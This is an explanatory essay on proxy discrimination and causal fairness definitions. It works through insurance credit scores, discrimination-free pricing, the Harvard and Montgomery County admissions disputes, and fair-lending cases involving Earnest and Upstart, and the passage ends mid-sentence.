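The definitions give different answers for the credit scores of 2007:

| Definition | Were the scores a proxy for race? |
|---|---|
| Intentional substitution | Only if insurers chose them for their link with race |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes, to a small extent |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Only if someone labels them a proxy, in which case they may not affect the price |
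| Colorado's draft | Yes, because their weight changed when the FTC added race |
| New York's search for causes of disparity | It would identify them whether or not they were a proxy |

### Discrimination-free pricing

An insurer could stop using a factor that is partly a proxy, but would then lose whatever information the factor provides about claims beyond its role as a proxy. In 2022 Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich published a method, which they called discrimination-free pricing, for keeping that information.

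Suppose an insurer has two groups of customers of equal size and one rating factor with two levels. Level a might be good credit and level b poor credit. Group 1 makes up 20% of the customers at level a and 80% of those at level b. Their expected claims costs are:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level a | 100 | 200 |
| Level b | 150 | 250 |

An insurer that ignores group charges the average cost at each level:

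$$\text{level a: } 0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 200 = 120$$

$$\text{level b: } 0.2 \times 150 + 0.8 \times 250 = 230$$

Customers with poor credit (level b) pay 110 more than those at level a, although within each group the two levels differ in cost by only 50. They pay the other 60, even if they are in group 0, because most people at their level belong to the more expensive group.

The method corrects this by giving the groups the same weights at both levels, namely their shares of all customers:

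$$\text{level a: } 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 200 = 150$$

$$\text{level b: } 0.5 \times 150 + 0.5 \times 250 = 200$$

The difference between the levels is now 50, as it should be. In general, with X as the group, M as the rating factors and Y as the claims cost, the two prices are:

$$\text{ignoring group} = \sum_x E(Y \mid X=x, M=m)\, P(X=x \mid M=m)$$

$$\text{corrected} = \sum_x E(Y \mid X=x, M=m)\, P(X=x)$$

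The insurer needs data on its customers' groups to fit the full model, but it doesn't need to know a new customer's group to set a price, because everybody at the same level pays the same amount.

The groups still pay different amounts on average:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, using group | 110 | 240 | 130 |
| Ignoring group | 142 | 208 | 66 |
| Corrected | 160 | 190 | 30 |

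The disparity remains even without the proxying, because group 1 is more often at level b, which does cost more to insure. If a lawmaker also bars the pathway through credit, this insurer has to charge everyone 175.

We can apply the FTC's comparison to the same numbers. Using the factor raises group 1's average price by 33, from 175 to 208, but by only 15 after the correction. The proxy effect is the remaining 18, more than half of the total increase, compared with about a ninth for African Americans in the FTC's data.

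The corrected prices cover the insurer's costs here, since both average 175, but this isn't always so. If group 1 cost 300 at level b instead of 250, the average cost would be 195 and the average corrected price only 187.5, so the insurer would have to charge more than the corrected prices.

Competition is a more serious difficulty. Customers at level a cost 120 on average but pay 150 after the correction, so a rival that ignores group can offer them a lower price. The insurer that made the correction is left with the customers at level b, who cost 230 on average but pay 200. The FTC warns that a firm that attracts the wrong customers in this way can collapse. Insurers are therefore unlikely to adopt the method unless a law or regulator requires all of them to.

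### When the past decisions were biased

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, use the same kind of averaging to handle past decisions that may have been discriminatory. In their example, loan clerks have charged non-white applicants higher interest than white applicants with the same salary. A developer trains software on the clerks' decisions but leaves out race. The software then gives weight to zip codes, which the clerks never used, because zip codes correlate with race. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination. Averaging over race gives zip code the same weight it has in the full model, which includes race. In this example, that weight is zero.

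The lender's correction uses the same arithmetic as the insurer's but is easier to justify, because the lender's software would otherwise copy the clerks' prejudice. The insurer's groups do differ in what they cost, at least as far as its data show, and correcting for those differences makes its predictions of claims less accurate.

Grabowicz and colleagues criticise path-specific methods for permitting a pathway without limiting its influence, which could allow redlining. Plečko and Bareinboim's later rule limits that influence to the pathway's effect on the real outcome. In the insurance example, if group affects the factor, its effect on costs through the factor is 30. The corresponding effect on prices is 66 when pricing ignores group, which breaks the rule, and exactly 30 when prices are corrected.

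Averaging also avoids choosing one group as the standard. Chiappa and Gillam's method would treat everybody as a member of group 0 and charge 100 and 150, which is 50 too little on average. Grabowicz and colleagues show that in linear models their averaging method is at least as accurate.

If discrimination has lowered some applicants' salaries, a lender can also apply the correction twice, first to the salaries and then to the interest rate. An insurer could do the same with credit scores if past lenders had treated black borrowers unfairly. But someone would first have to decide that this part of the pathway is barred and estimate how large its effect is.

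### Testing insurers' prices

Regulators and researchers often see only an insurer's prices. Huang and Hooker tested 34 car insurers in Illinois using quotes that ProPublica and Consumer Reports published in 2017. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a Toyota Camry, and only the zip code varied. The quotes therefore isolate the effect of where a customer lives, but they can't show how credit scores affect prices.

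Huang and Hooker compared premiums in mostly non-white and mostly white zip codes, adjusting for the state's figures on claims costs and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. All 34 insurers charged more in the mostly non-white zip codes, with differences of $34 to $158 a year, or 9% to 43%.

Huang and Hooker assumed that an insurer's gap was too large unless the data showed that it was within two limits, one of 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and the other based on the four-fifths ratio. This puts the burden of proof on the insurer, much as disparate impact law puts it on an employer. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no gap until the data show otherwise, so an insurer can pass just because the sample is too small. No insurer passed Huang and Hooker's test, but the result depends heavily on the choice of limit, since 17 of the 34 would have passed under the four-fifths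 limit alone.

Huang and Hooker then tested for proxy effects by adding the zip code's racial make-up to the model and checking whether the weight on the state's risk figure changed. Under the usual formula for the margin of error, none of the changes were significant. But that formula assumes the two models were fitted to separate data. Both were fitted to the same prices, so their errors largely cancel out. With a corrected formula, the margin of error was about a twelfth as large, and the change was significant for every insurer. For 16 of them, it also exceeded 10%, the threshold Huang and Hooker had chosen.

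The price gap is better supported than the proxy result. The state's risk figure covers all insurers together, and the industry has argued that it doesn't match each company's own losses. The figure also may not be part of any insurer's formula, so a change in its weight doesn't show which of the insurer's factors is a proxy.

### Guessing customers' race

Insurers often don't know their customers' race, so regulators expect some of them to estimate it. A common method combines first name, surname and address. For instance, someone is more likely to be Hispanic if their surname is Garcia or if they live in a largely Hispanic area.

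*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tested this method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The method classified about 32% of the black voters as white. Errors like these tend to make a price gap look smaller. If black drivers pay $10 more than white drivers, and a quarter of the people whom the method labels black are really white, the labelled group pays only $7.50 more on average.

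But errors in estimating race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues assigned each voter the average car insurance price for their zip code, age and sex. The average was $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters using self-reported race, and $3.42 higher using estimated race. After controls for age, sex and neighbourhood conditions, the gaps were $1.74 and $2.27. The estimation method tends to assign people to the majority group in their area, so it partly measures differences between neighbourhoods instead of between people. This problem may be smaller with real prices, which also depend on factors such as driving record and credit.

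An insurer could therefore pass or fail a test because of mistakes about who its customers are. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a diagnostic tool. They also suggest letting a trusted third party hold data on race and run the test without showing the insurer the data.

### Colorado's two laws

A legislature can settle the matter by banning a factor. California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Hawaii did not allow credit scores in car insurance between 1996 and 2003. The FTC warned that bans can lead insurers to avoid risky customers or spend money on finding substitutes. But it found that the number of drivers who had to use state-run insurance of last resort followed nearly the same trend in states that allowed scores and states that didn't. This is only a rough measure, but it suggests that neither the bans nor the scores had much effect on the supply of insurance.

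Prince and Schwarcz doubt that banning individual factors will work against software that can find new ones. One of their proposals is to let insurers use only the factors that a law or regulator has approved. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law review article, suggests that lawmakers could instead cap how much a variable may act as a proxy.

Colorado's 2021 insurance law sets a general standard for external consumer data, including credit scores, and the algorithms that use it. An insurer breaks the law if its use of such data correlates with race or another protected attribute, the use disproportionately harms a group defined by that attribute, and the harm exceeds the data's reasonable correlation with insurance losses and costs.

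This wording leaves a lot open, so the testing rules matter a great deal. In the pricing example, group 1 pays 66 more than group 0 when the insurer ignores group, but costs the insurer 130 more. The insurer could therefore argue that the harm is well within the correlation with losses, even though more than half of the difference between its two prices comes from proxying.

The 2023 draft of those rules applies to life insurance, not car insurance. Insurers would estimate their customers' race from names and addresses, then check for statistically significant racial differences in approval rates and premiums after allowing for a limited set of approved factors. A significant difference would count against the insurer if it exceeded 5 percentage points in approval rates or 5% of the average premium. Insurers would search for proxies by comparing models with and without race. Huang and Hooker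 point out that a small insurer could pass the first check just because it has too few customers for any difference to be significant.

The list of approved factors is in effect a list of permitted pathways. If the regulator approved credit history, the first check would no longer show any racial gap that credit history explains. The regulator would therefore decide most of what the legislature's standard means.

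Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered important decisions beyond insurance, in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. It required developers and users of AI systems that make such decisions to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unintended disparate impact. The legislature delayed the act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a law that contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

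The best argument for such a duty is that software can use a proxy without anyone at the company knowing, as Prince and Schwarcz explain, and the company can check for this more easily than its customers can.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, challenged the act in court. It argued that the duty violated free speech by forcing developers to change what their systems say to suit the state's views on fairness. This is a plausible worry about a chatbot's answers to political questions, but much less so about a car insurance price or a credit limit, which are commercial decisions about a customer.

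The Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that the act violated equal protection because it pushed companies to treat people differently by race. Its Office of Legal Counsel soon made the same argument about disparate impact in employment. The department also objected that the act exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. That exemption was a real weakness, because it allowed some deliberate distinctions by race in a law against discrimination. The department's first argument is weaker against discrimination-free pricing, which uses race to work out prices but charges customers of different races the same price if their rating factors match. It would be much stronger against a company that simply gave black customers a discount.

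Colorado replaced its AI Act but not its insurance law, so it now treats similar software differently depending on who uses it. An insurer whose use of credit data disproportionately harms black customers may have to show that the harm reflects real losses. An employer that uses the same data to reject applicants has no such duty under the state's AI law, so applicants have to rely on Title VII and other ordinary discrimination laws.

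## Harvard and Montgomery County: what may stand in for race in admissions

A selective college produces some of its own rating factors, whereas insurers get a customer's credit history from outside. Harvard's admissions officers rated applicants on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities, with 1 as the best mark. The personal rating covered traits such as leadership, self-confidence and grit. In 2014 Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes racial preferences, sued Harvard, alleging that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. The two sides disagreed about whether the personal rating partly stood in for race.

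The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) compared applicants in the top tenth by grades and test scores. In that group, 22.2% of Asian Americans had a personal rating of 1 or 2, compared with 29.6% of white applicants, 34.2% of Hispanic applicants and 47% of African American applicants.

### Two experts and one rating

Each side hired an economist to estimate how being Asian American rather than white affected an applicant's chances, holding other factors fixed. Peter Arcidiacono, for SFFA, left the personal rating out of his model because he believed that race affected it. He estimated that the average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a personal rating of 2 or better, and would have had a 21.6% chance if race had played no part. Harvard offered no estimate of its own. If admissions officers did mark Asian Americans down, an Asian American applicant would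 tend to be stronger than a white applicant with the same rating, so a model that controls for the rating would miss part of the penalty.

David Card, Harvard's expert witness, kept the personal rating in his statistical model. The rating reflects essays and recommendation letters that are hard to quantify, and without it, real differences between applicants could look like an effect of race. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white students had very strong recommendations from their schools, compared with about 37% of Asian Americans.

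The models also differed in other ways:

| | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included |
| Recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants on the dean's list | Left out | Included |
| Six years of applicants | Combined | Modelled year by year |
| Parents' occupation and intended career | Left out | Included |
| Effect of being Asian American | Negative and statistically significant | Slightly negative and not significant; positive in three of the six years |

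Judge Allison Burroughs accepted that a model of racial discrimination should generally leave out variables that race affects, because they absorb part of race's effect. But she thought that dropping the personal rating would lose too much information, so she considered results with and without it. She mostly used Card's model, which showed a disadvantage for Asian Americans of well below one percentage point in both versions. The disadvantage was statistically significant only when the rating was left out.

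Ransom and Arcidiacono later estimated that Asian Americans' admission rate would be 19% higher without the penalty. At a college that admits 5% of a group, a 19% increase is just under one percentage point, so their estimate is closer to the judge's figure than it first appears. They also found that including the personal rating removes less than half of the penalty, so the rating accounts for only part of the disagreement between the experts.

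Another part is the choice of which applicants to include in the model. The athletes and other specially favoured applicants made up about 30% of admitted students. Burroughs wanted them included because she doubted that Harvard would discriminate only against everyone else. That is a reasonable argument about motive, but it is weaker about effect, because Harvard admitted 86% of recruited athletes. A slightly lower personal rating can't have changed their chances much, and including them may hide a penalty on ordinary applicants.

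### Which part of the rating was Harvard's responsibility

Race could affect the personal rating through an applicant's school, for instance if teachers write less warmly about Asian American students. It could also affect the rating through the admissions officer, who might rate an Asian American lower than a white applicant with the same file. Burroughs counted only the second pathway as discrimination by Harvard. She described a direct effect of race as one "internal to the Harvard admissions process" and held that officers were not responsible for bias in the letters they received.

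Neither expert's model separates these pathways. Leaving the rating out counts both against Harvard, along with any real differences in personal qualities that the other variables miss. Including the rating removes both from the estimate, even if the officers were biased. The effect Burroughs wanted therefore probably lay between the two estimates. A name-swapping experiment could have measured it more closely, although a letter or essay might still reveal an applicant's background.

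Burroughs concluded that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated. The officers had testified credibly that they did not use race in the personal rating, and she thought most of the gap came from recommendations, earlier achievements or real differences. She acknowledged that unconscious bias might have had a slight effect and that nobody had fully explained the gap.

Harvard did not have to justify passing on the teachers' bias, though an employer in a disparate impact case would have, because SFFA had to prove intentional discrimination. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard* (2020), two judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the decision and rejected SFFA's argument that the rating had to be removed from the model. Their ruling didn't establish that Card's approach was better, because appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings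 of fact only for clear error.

### Tainted variables in pay cases

Lawyers in pay discrimination cases call a control like the personal rating a tainted variable if the employer's own discrimination may have affected it. The classic example is a professor's rank. Suppose a university employs 100 men and 100 women and pays full professors $120,000 and everyone else $90,000. It has promoted 60 of the men but only 40 of the women:

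$$\text{men's average: } 0.6 \times 120{,}000 + 0.4 \times 90{,}000 = 108{,}000$$

$$\text{women's average: } 0.4 \times 120{,}000 + 0.6 \times 90{,}000 = 102{,}000$$

Women earn $6,000 less on average, but the gap disappears in a model that controls for rank. If the university promoted women less often than equally good men, controlling for rank hides $6,000 of discrimination. If the men had published more, a model without rank would wrongly attribute the gap to the university's pay and promotion decisions. The salary figures are the same in both cases, so someone has to investigate the promotions.

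In Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz (1989), a federal appeals court took this approach. It let the university use rank as a control because the women suing had not shown that the university discriminated when it awarded ranks. Plaintiffs who want to drop a control as tainted may therefore have to prove discrimination in the control itself, as well as the discrimination they are suing over.

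In Bazemore v. Friday (1986), the Supreme Court had made it easier for plaintiffs to use regressions that left variables out. North Carolina's agricultural extension service had kept separate branches for black and white staff until 1965 and had paid black staff less. A regression showed that in 1974 black employees still earned $331 a year less than white employees with the same job title, education and length of service. An appeals court refused to accept the regression as evidence of discrimination because the regression omitted other influences on pay. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a missing variable normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it.

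Under this rule, a court could hear Arcidiacono's evidence despite the missing rating but still find it unconvincing. The Court did not say how to tell whether a variable is tainted. Even the $331 could be too low, since it compares people with the same job title, and the service might also have been slower to promote black employees. The Court did hold that the service had to correct pay differences left over from before Title VII covered it. An employer is therefore responsible for a disadvantage that its own earlier discrimination created, whereas Burroughs did not hold Harvard responsible for one that teachers created.

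### What the Supreme Court decided in 2023

The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard without deciding whether the personal rating was biased. Harvard openly considered race in admissions, and Burroughs had found that race was decisive for about 45% of the African American and Hispanic students it admitted. The Court held that this violated the right to equal protection. It found Harvard's goals, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure. It also found that Harvard's use of race had no end date, relied on stereotypes, and disadvantaged some applicants because of their race.

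The ruling barred the direct pathway from race to admission but permitted a narrow indirect one. Applicants may still write about how race affected their lives, and a college may give them credit for the courage they showed in facing discrimination, for example, but not for race itself. Colleges can also still rate character, so another applicant could bring the same complaint about a personal rating, and the experts would again have to decide whether to control for it.

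The Court also warned colleges against doing indirectly what they may not do directly. It did not explain how to tell when a race-neutral rule does this. Its next major admissions case concerns a school district whose rule never mentions race.

### Montgomery County's magnet schools

Montgomery County, Maryland, has selective programmes at four middle schools. In the 2013–14 school year, Asian Americans made up 14.8% of the district's students but held nearly half of the places in these programmes, while black and Hispanic students made up nearly half of the district and held less than 15% of the places. Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026) reproduces the court rulings that describe what the district did next.

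Until 2017, parents applied for their children, and the district considered grades, an aptitude test and teachers' recommendations. It then began to screen all fifth-graders and compare their test scores with those of students at schools with similar poverty levels, a practice called local norming. It also considered whether a strong student already had enough academic peers at the local school. During the pandemic, the district replaced the aptitude test and final selection with a lottery. To enter the lottery, students need good grades, a high enough reading level and a score in the 85th percentile on a standard test, though the district still applies local norming to the percentiles.

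The Association for Education Fairness, a group of mostly Asian American parents, says the district chose these factors for their racial effect. Asian American students are concentrated in a few low-poverty, high-performing schools. According to its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), students at the lowest-poverty schools needed a maths score in the 93rd percentile districtwide to enter the lottery, while students at the highest-poverty schools needed only the 60th. The parents also quote a board member who, before the 2017 changes, wanted more than a "blind and neutral" process.

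The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) answers that staff designed the lottery because the pandemic made it unsafe to bring children together for an exam. By the time the district decided to keep the lottery, it had a new superintendent and mostly new board members, and the parents cite no discriminatory remark by anyone who designed it. Strong students who are not selected also receive advanced teaching at their local schools.

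The pandemic is a good explanation for dropping the exam but not for local norming, which the district had introduced earlier. The district could defend local norming because a child who scores well at a poor school may have more potential than the score reflects. The rule also treats white and Asian American students at the same low-poverty school identically. Whether it is racially discriminatory therefore depends largely on why officials adopted it.

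A path-specific analysis could measure the pathway from race through elementary school and the lottery cut-off to admission, but the result would be the same whether officials wanted to help poor children or to admit fewer Asian Americans. Under Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp. (1977), courts look for motive in other evidence, including a policy's history, officials' statements, departures from normal procedure and whether the policy affects one race more than another. The parents must show that officials acted at least partly because of the effect on Asian Americans, not just that officials knew about it.

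### Three ways to measure the harm

The trial judge dismissed the case in 2022, first because the parents had not shown that the lottery harmed Asian American students as a group. She compared their share of places with their share of applicants, which under universal screening meant their share of all fifth-graders. The parents wanted to compare their share of places before and after the change. Her opinion gives these figures:

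| School | Share of applicants, lottery | Share of places, year before lottery | Share of places, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takoma Park | 13.2% | 35.4% | 20.8% |
| Roberto Clemente | 16.5% | 44.4% | 29.3% |
| Eastern | 13.2% | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| Martin Luther King Jr. | 16.5% | 24.3% | 32.0% |

Asian Americans did better than their share of applicants at every school, but worse than the year before at three of the four. (The district's brief reports an increase at two schools, while the judge's figures show one only at Martin Luther King Jr.)

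Both comparisons have problems. A before-and-after comparison uses the old system as the standard even if that system was unfair, and could make it hard to reform a policy that already disadvantages some group. It also attributes to the new rule the effects of anything else that changed that year. The comparison with applicants is misleading if the group has stronger qualifications on average. Officials could deliberately halve the group's share of places and escape liability as long as it stayed above the group's share of applicants. Here the applicants also include every fifth-grader who never had a realistic chance of a place.

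A causal analyst would instead change only the disputed factor, local norming. Suppose Asian Americans make up 16% of fifth-graders and held 45% of places under an old exam. They would make up 40% of the students in a lottery with one district-wide cut-off, but 30% with local norming. Because the lottery is random, these are also their expected shares of places. The new rule leaves them 14 percentage points above their share of fifth-graders and 15 points below their old share of places, but local norming itself lowers their expected share by 10 points.

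Someone still has to choose the alternative rule for this comparison. A single cut-off seems the natural choice, because the parents object to different cut-offs for different schools. Comparing against it would measure the effect of local norming even if Asian Americans remained well represented overall.

### The split between appeals courts

Appeals courts disagree about whether a group must fall below an overall benchmark before its members can win. The First Circuit, in a case from Boston, and the Fourth Circuit, in a case from Fairfax County, Virginia, rejected claims from groups that were still doing well compared with that benchmark. In February 2026, the Fourth Circuit applied its Fairfax ruling to the Montgomery County case and upheld its dismissal.

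The Second Circuit ruled the other way in a case about New York City's specialised high schools. The city had restricted a special route into these schools, which excluded some Asian American students, but the total number of Asian Americans admitted rose in some years. The court held that the excluded students could still sue. In a 2026 Philadelphia case, the Third Circuit agreed that harm to a group as a whole is only one way to prove a discriminatory effect.

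All four courts require proof of both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect, so the Montgomery County board denies that there is a real split. But the courts disagree about what counts as an effect. The New York and Philadelphia approach resembles the Supreme Court's in Connecticut v. Teal, where the Court looked at individuals rather than the overall result. Teal applied a statute that doesn't require proof of motive, so it doesn't settle the constitutional question, but the Court's concern for individuals applies here too.

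On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. According to its docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), it will decide only whether plaintiffs must show that the group suffered an overall disparate impact "relative to its share of the applicant pool". The parents' main brief is due on 10 December 2026 and the district's on 19 January 2027. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) explains that the case could continue if the parents win. They would still have to prove motive, and the trial judge found no facts suggesting that the district adopted the lottery to discriminate. The Fourth Circuit did not rule on that finding.

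### When causal fairness leads to a lottery

Montgomery County chose a lottery partly because it was simple to run. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that a college can also end up with one by trying to satisfy a causal definition of fairness. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only race and test scores. One group has fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers both its preparation for college and its scores. The college values each applicant as follows:

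$$\text{value} = \text{chance of graduating} + \lambda \times (\text{1 if in the disadvantaged group, otherwise 0})$$

A larger λ means the college cares more about diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues found the best admissions policy under each of five causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy with the same number of places admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates.

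Path-specific fairness performed especially badly. Nilforoshan and colleagues permitted the pathway from race through preparation and barred the one through coaching. They required that changing race along the barred pathway not change the average chance of admission among applicants with the same race and score. The only policy that met this requirement gave every applicant the same chance, whatever their score.

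To see why, take the applicants with the best chance of admission, say 90%. If their race changed along the barred pathway, they would have a range of scores in the other group, and their average chance would still have to be 90%. Since nobody has a better chance than 90%, the average can be that high only if everyone with those scores has a 90% chance. If any score is possible after the change, everyone in the other group must have a 90% chance. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone in the first group must too. If the college has places for only half of its applicants, everyone's chance must be 50%. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by score.

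Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a more general theorem. For almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is worse than some other available policy in the eyes of every decision-maker they consider. Two of the other definitions have the same problem. "Almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a population drawn at random would have no chance of being one. The theorem makes several assumptions:

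- The number of places is limited.
- Decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group. They may differ in how much they value diversity.
- Applicants' values vary smoothly, without large clusters at exactly the same value.
- The fairness condition holds exactly, and separately for at least two kinds of applicant.

### What a defender can answer

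A defender of path-specific fairness can point out that the better policies generally use race. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an efficient policy sets a cut-off for each group. Suppose a college has 100 places and two groups of 100 applicants. In group 0, 60 have high scores and 40 have low scores, while in group 1 the numbers are reversed. High scorers have a 90% chance of graduating and low scorers 50%. The college could choose among these policies:

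| Policy | Students from group 1 | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for everyone | 50 | 70 |
| 48 high scorers from group 0; 40 high and 12 low scorers from group 1 | 52 | 85 |
| All high scorers, regardless of race | 40 | 90 |

The second policy produces more graduates than the lottery and admits more students from group 1, but it rejects 12 high scorers from group 0 while admitting 12 low scorers from group 1. American colleges can't do this after the 2023 ruling. The third policy ignores race and produces more graduates than the lottery, but admits fewer students from group 1. In this example, no policy that ignores race does better than the lottery on both measures, because the only way to admit more of group 1 is to replace high scorers with low scorers.

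The theorem also compares policies only by their results. A defender may think a college shouldn't let a barred pathway affect anyone's chances, even if everyone who cares about graduation and diversity would prefer the results of doing so. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it rejected Harvard's use of race even though the college valued the resulting class.

Other versions of path-specific fairness are less demanding. Nabi and Shpitser require only that an average effect across many people be close to zero. The argument that leads to a lottery doesn't apply to their method, and the general theorem, as stated, doesn't cover a limit on the overall average alone.

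The lottery result also fails if the barred pathway changes everyone's score by the same amount. If unequal access to coaching lowers the score of each member of group 1 by exactly 50 points, the college can satisfy path-specific fairness by setting group 1's cut-off 50 points lower. Chiappa and Gillam's method of correcting each person's record works this way in simple linear models. Nilforoshan and colleagues doubt that real effects are so uniform, and they are probably right, since a student who would never have paid for coaching would get the same score with or without access to it.

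Even if the effect is uniform, the college has to use race to set a lower cut-off for one group. A US college couldn't lawfully do that, so the defender can't rely on this correction while objecting that the better policies in the theorem are illegal.

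## Student loans: default rates at the applicant's college

A student's college can later affect what the student pays to borrow. Earnest, a US student loan company, used to score some applicants partly on their college's cohort default rate, the share of the college's federal student loan borrowers who default within about three years of starting to repay. The Department of Education publishes these rates and uses them to judge colleges, and it can cut off federal aid to those with very high rates. Earnest used the rate to help predict whether an individual borrower would repay.

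The disputed pathway is:

$$\text{race} \rightarrow \text{college} \rightarrow \text{college's default rate} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

A lender could defend this pathway by arguing that the rate predicts repayment. A college with weak teaching or few links to employers may leave its graduates less able to repay, and its default rate would reflect that. Young borrowers also tend to have little income or credit history, so the lender has little other evidence. A low default rate at their college may get some of them a loan they would not otherwise get.

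The main objection is that the rate describes an applicant's classmates. Suppose that the choice of college makes no difference to repayment. Borrowers whose families can help them default 5% of the time, and other borrowers 15%. At college A, 80% of the students have such families, compared with 20% at college B:

$$\text{college A: } 0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 15\% = 7\%$$

$$\text{college B: } 0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 15\% = 13\%$$

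Both rates are correct averages, but neither matches any borrower's actual risk. A graduate of B with family help has a 5% risk of default but pays for a 13% risk, while a graduate of A without help has a 15% risk but pays for a 7% risk. If black students have less family wealth and more often attend B, they are more likely to pay the higher price, whatever their own circumstances. The lender could predict default better by asking about family help, but that would open another pathway from race to the price of the loan, through wealth.

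Earnest used the rate for refinancing, in which a new loan replaces a borrower's existing student loans. These borrowers have usually left college and have a job and a payment record, so the lender has less need for data on their classmates' defaults.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell. In her office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Campbell presented the agreement as a warning to other lenders. The legal agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the state's allegations.

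Earnest's refinancing model was a scorecard. Staff chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default, and applicants with higher scores got lower interest rates. Until 13 September 2017, the score included the cohort default rate of the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that using this rate made black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be denied or offered worse terms, but published no figures for the size of the difference.

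Dropping the variable may not have ended its influence. Earnest launched a second model in 2019, for new student loans, and the attorney general alleged that the company designed it at least partly to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions. As Grabowicz and colleagues showed with zip codes, software trained on past decisions can use other inputs in place of one that was removed.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest's rule on immigration status created a risk of disparate outcomes by national origin, a protected attribute in lending. Until 30 June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders). It applied this rule before looking at their ability to repay, although a lender might argue that it is harder to collect a debt from someone who has to leave the country.

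The attorney general also alleged that Earnest never tested its models, or their weighted inputs, for disparate impact. Company policy required written confirmation that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending policy, but the compliance officer never received any. Until 2018, staff could also override the model, for example by giving a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm, and Earnest had no written policy on when to do so.

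Rejected applicants were unlikely to find this out. A lender must give them specific reasons for a rejection, but Earnest's staff picked these from a drop-down menu that at times left out some of the education variables. Someone whose college had lowered their score could therefore be given a reason other than their college.

Earnest agreed not to use the cohort default rate or a college's rank in any model, and to end the green card rule. It must test its models and automatic rejection rules every year and after events such as a model update. It must keep records of each decision for four years, set up a team to oversee its algorithms, and send the attorney general a compliance report followed by annual reports for three years.

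Earnest denied breaking the law, and the settlement doesn't prove that it did. No court considered how well the cohort default rate predicted repayment or whether Earnest had a better alternative. Giving up the variable made little difference to Earnest, since it had stopped using it in the refinancing model nearly eight years earlier. The settlement is an agreement between Earnest and a state official, and it bars the pathway only for Earnest.

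### Upstart and its independent monitor

A similar dispute over Upstart, an online lending platform that uses machine learning, led to a closer examination of the evidence. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of some mostly black or Hispanic colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. The group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, then agreed with Upstart to have the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model as an independent monitor.

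Before the monitor began work, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. If one of those colleges has graduates who earn $44,000, which is 10% above the average for such colleges, the model treats it like one of the other colleges whose graduates earn $55,000.

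The adjustment removes the average difference between the two groups of colleges but keeps the differences within each group, so the model's decision still depends partly on the default rate at the applicant's college. Because the adjustment is based on the college rather than the applicant's race, a white graduate of a historically black college benefits too, while a black graduate of a college that is 60% black gets no adjustment.

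Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, describes two kinds of test. The monitor first looked for close proxies, meaning variables that predict repayment solely or largely because they correlate with a protected attribute. It found no good evidence of any, but it examined variables one at a time, so it could not rule out that the machine learning model combined several harmless-looking variables into something that reveals race.

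The monitor then found that Upstart's model approved black applicants at a meaningfully lower rate than white applicants. The comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness, as Relman Colfax had explained in 2021, so the gap alone didn't show that Upstart had broken the law. Under the monitor's method, however, the gap required a search for a less discriminatory alternative.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

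A lender can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but approve different people. It can change the inputs, the type of model or the training settings, or use techniques designed to reduce disparities. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Algorithmic UDAP* with public data on incomes, German loans and Boston mortgages. For each dataset, they obtained between 250 and 464 models whose accuracy was within 10% of the best one.

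The lender then needs a measure of disparity and a tolerance, which is the amount of accuracy it is willing to lose. A common measure is the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, as in the four-fifths rule. The search then comes down to this:

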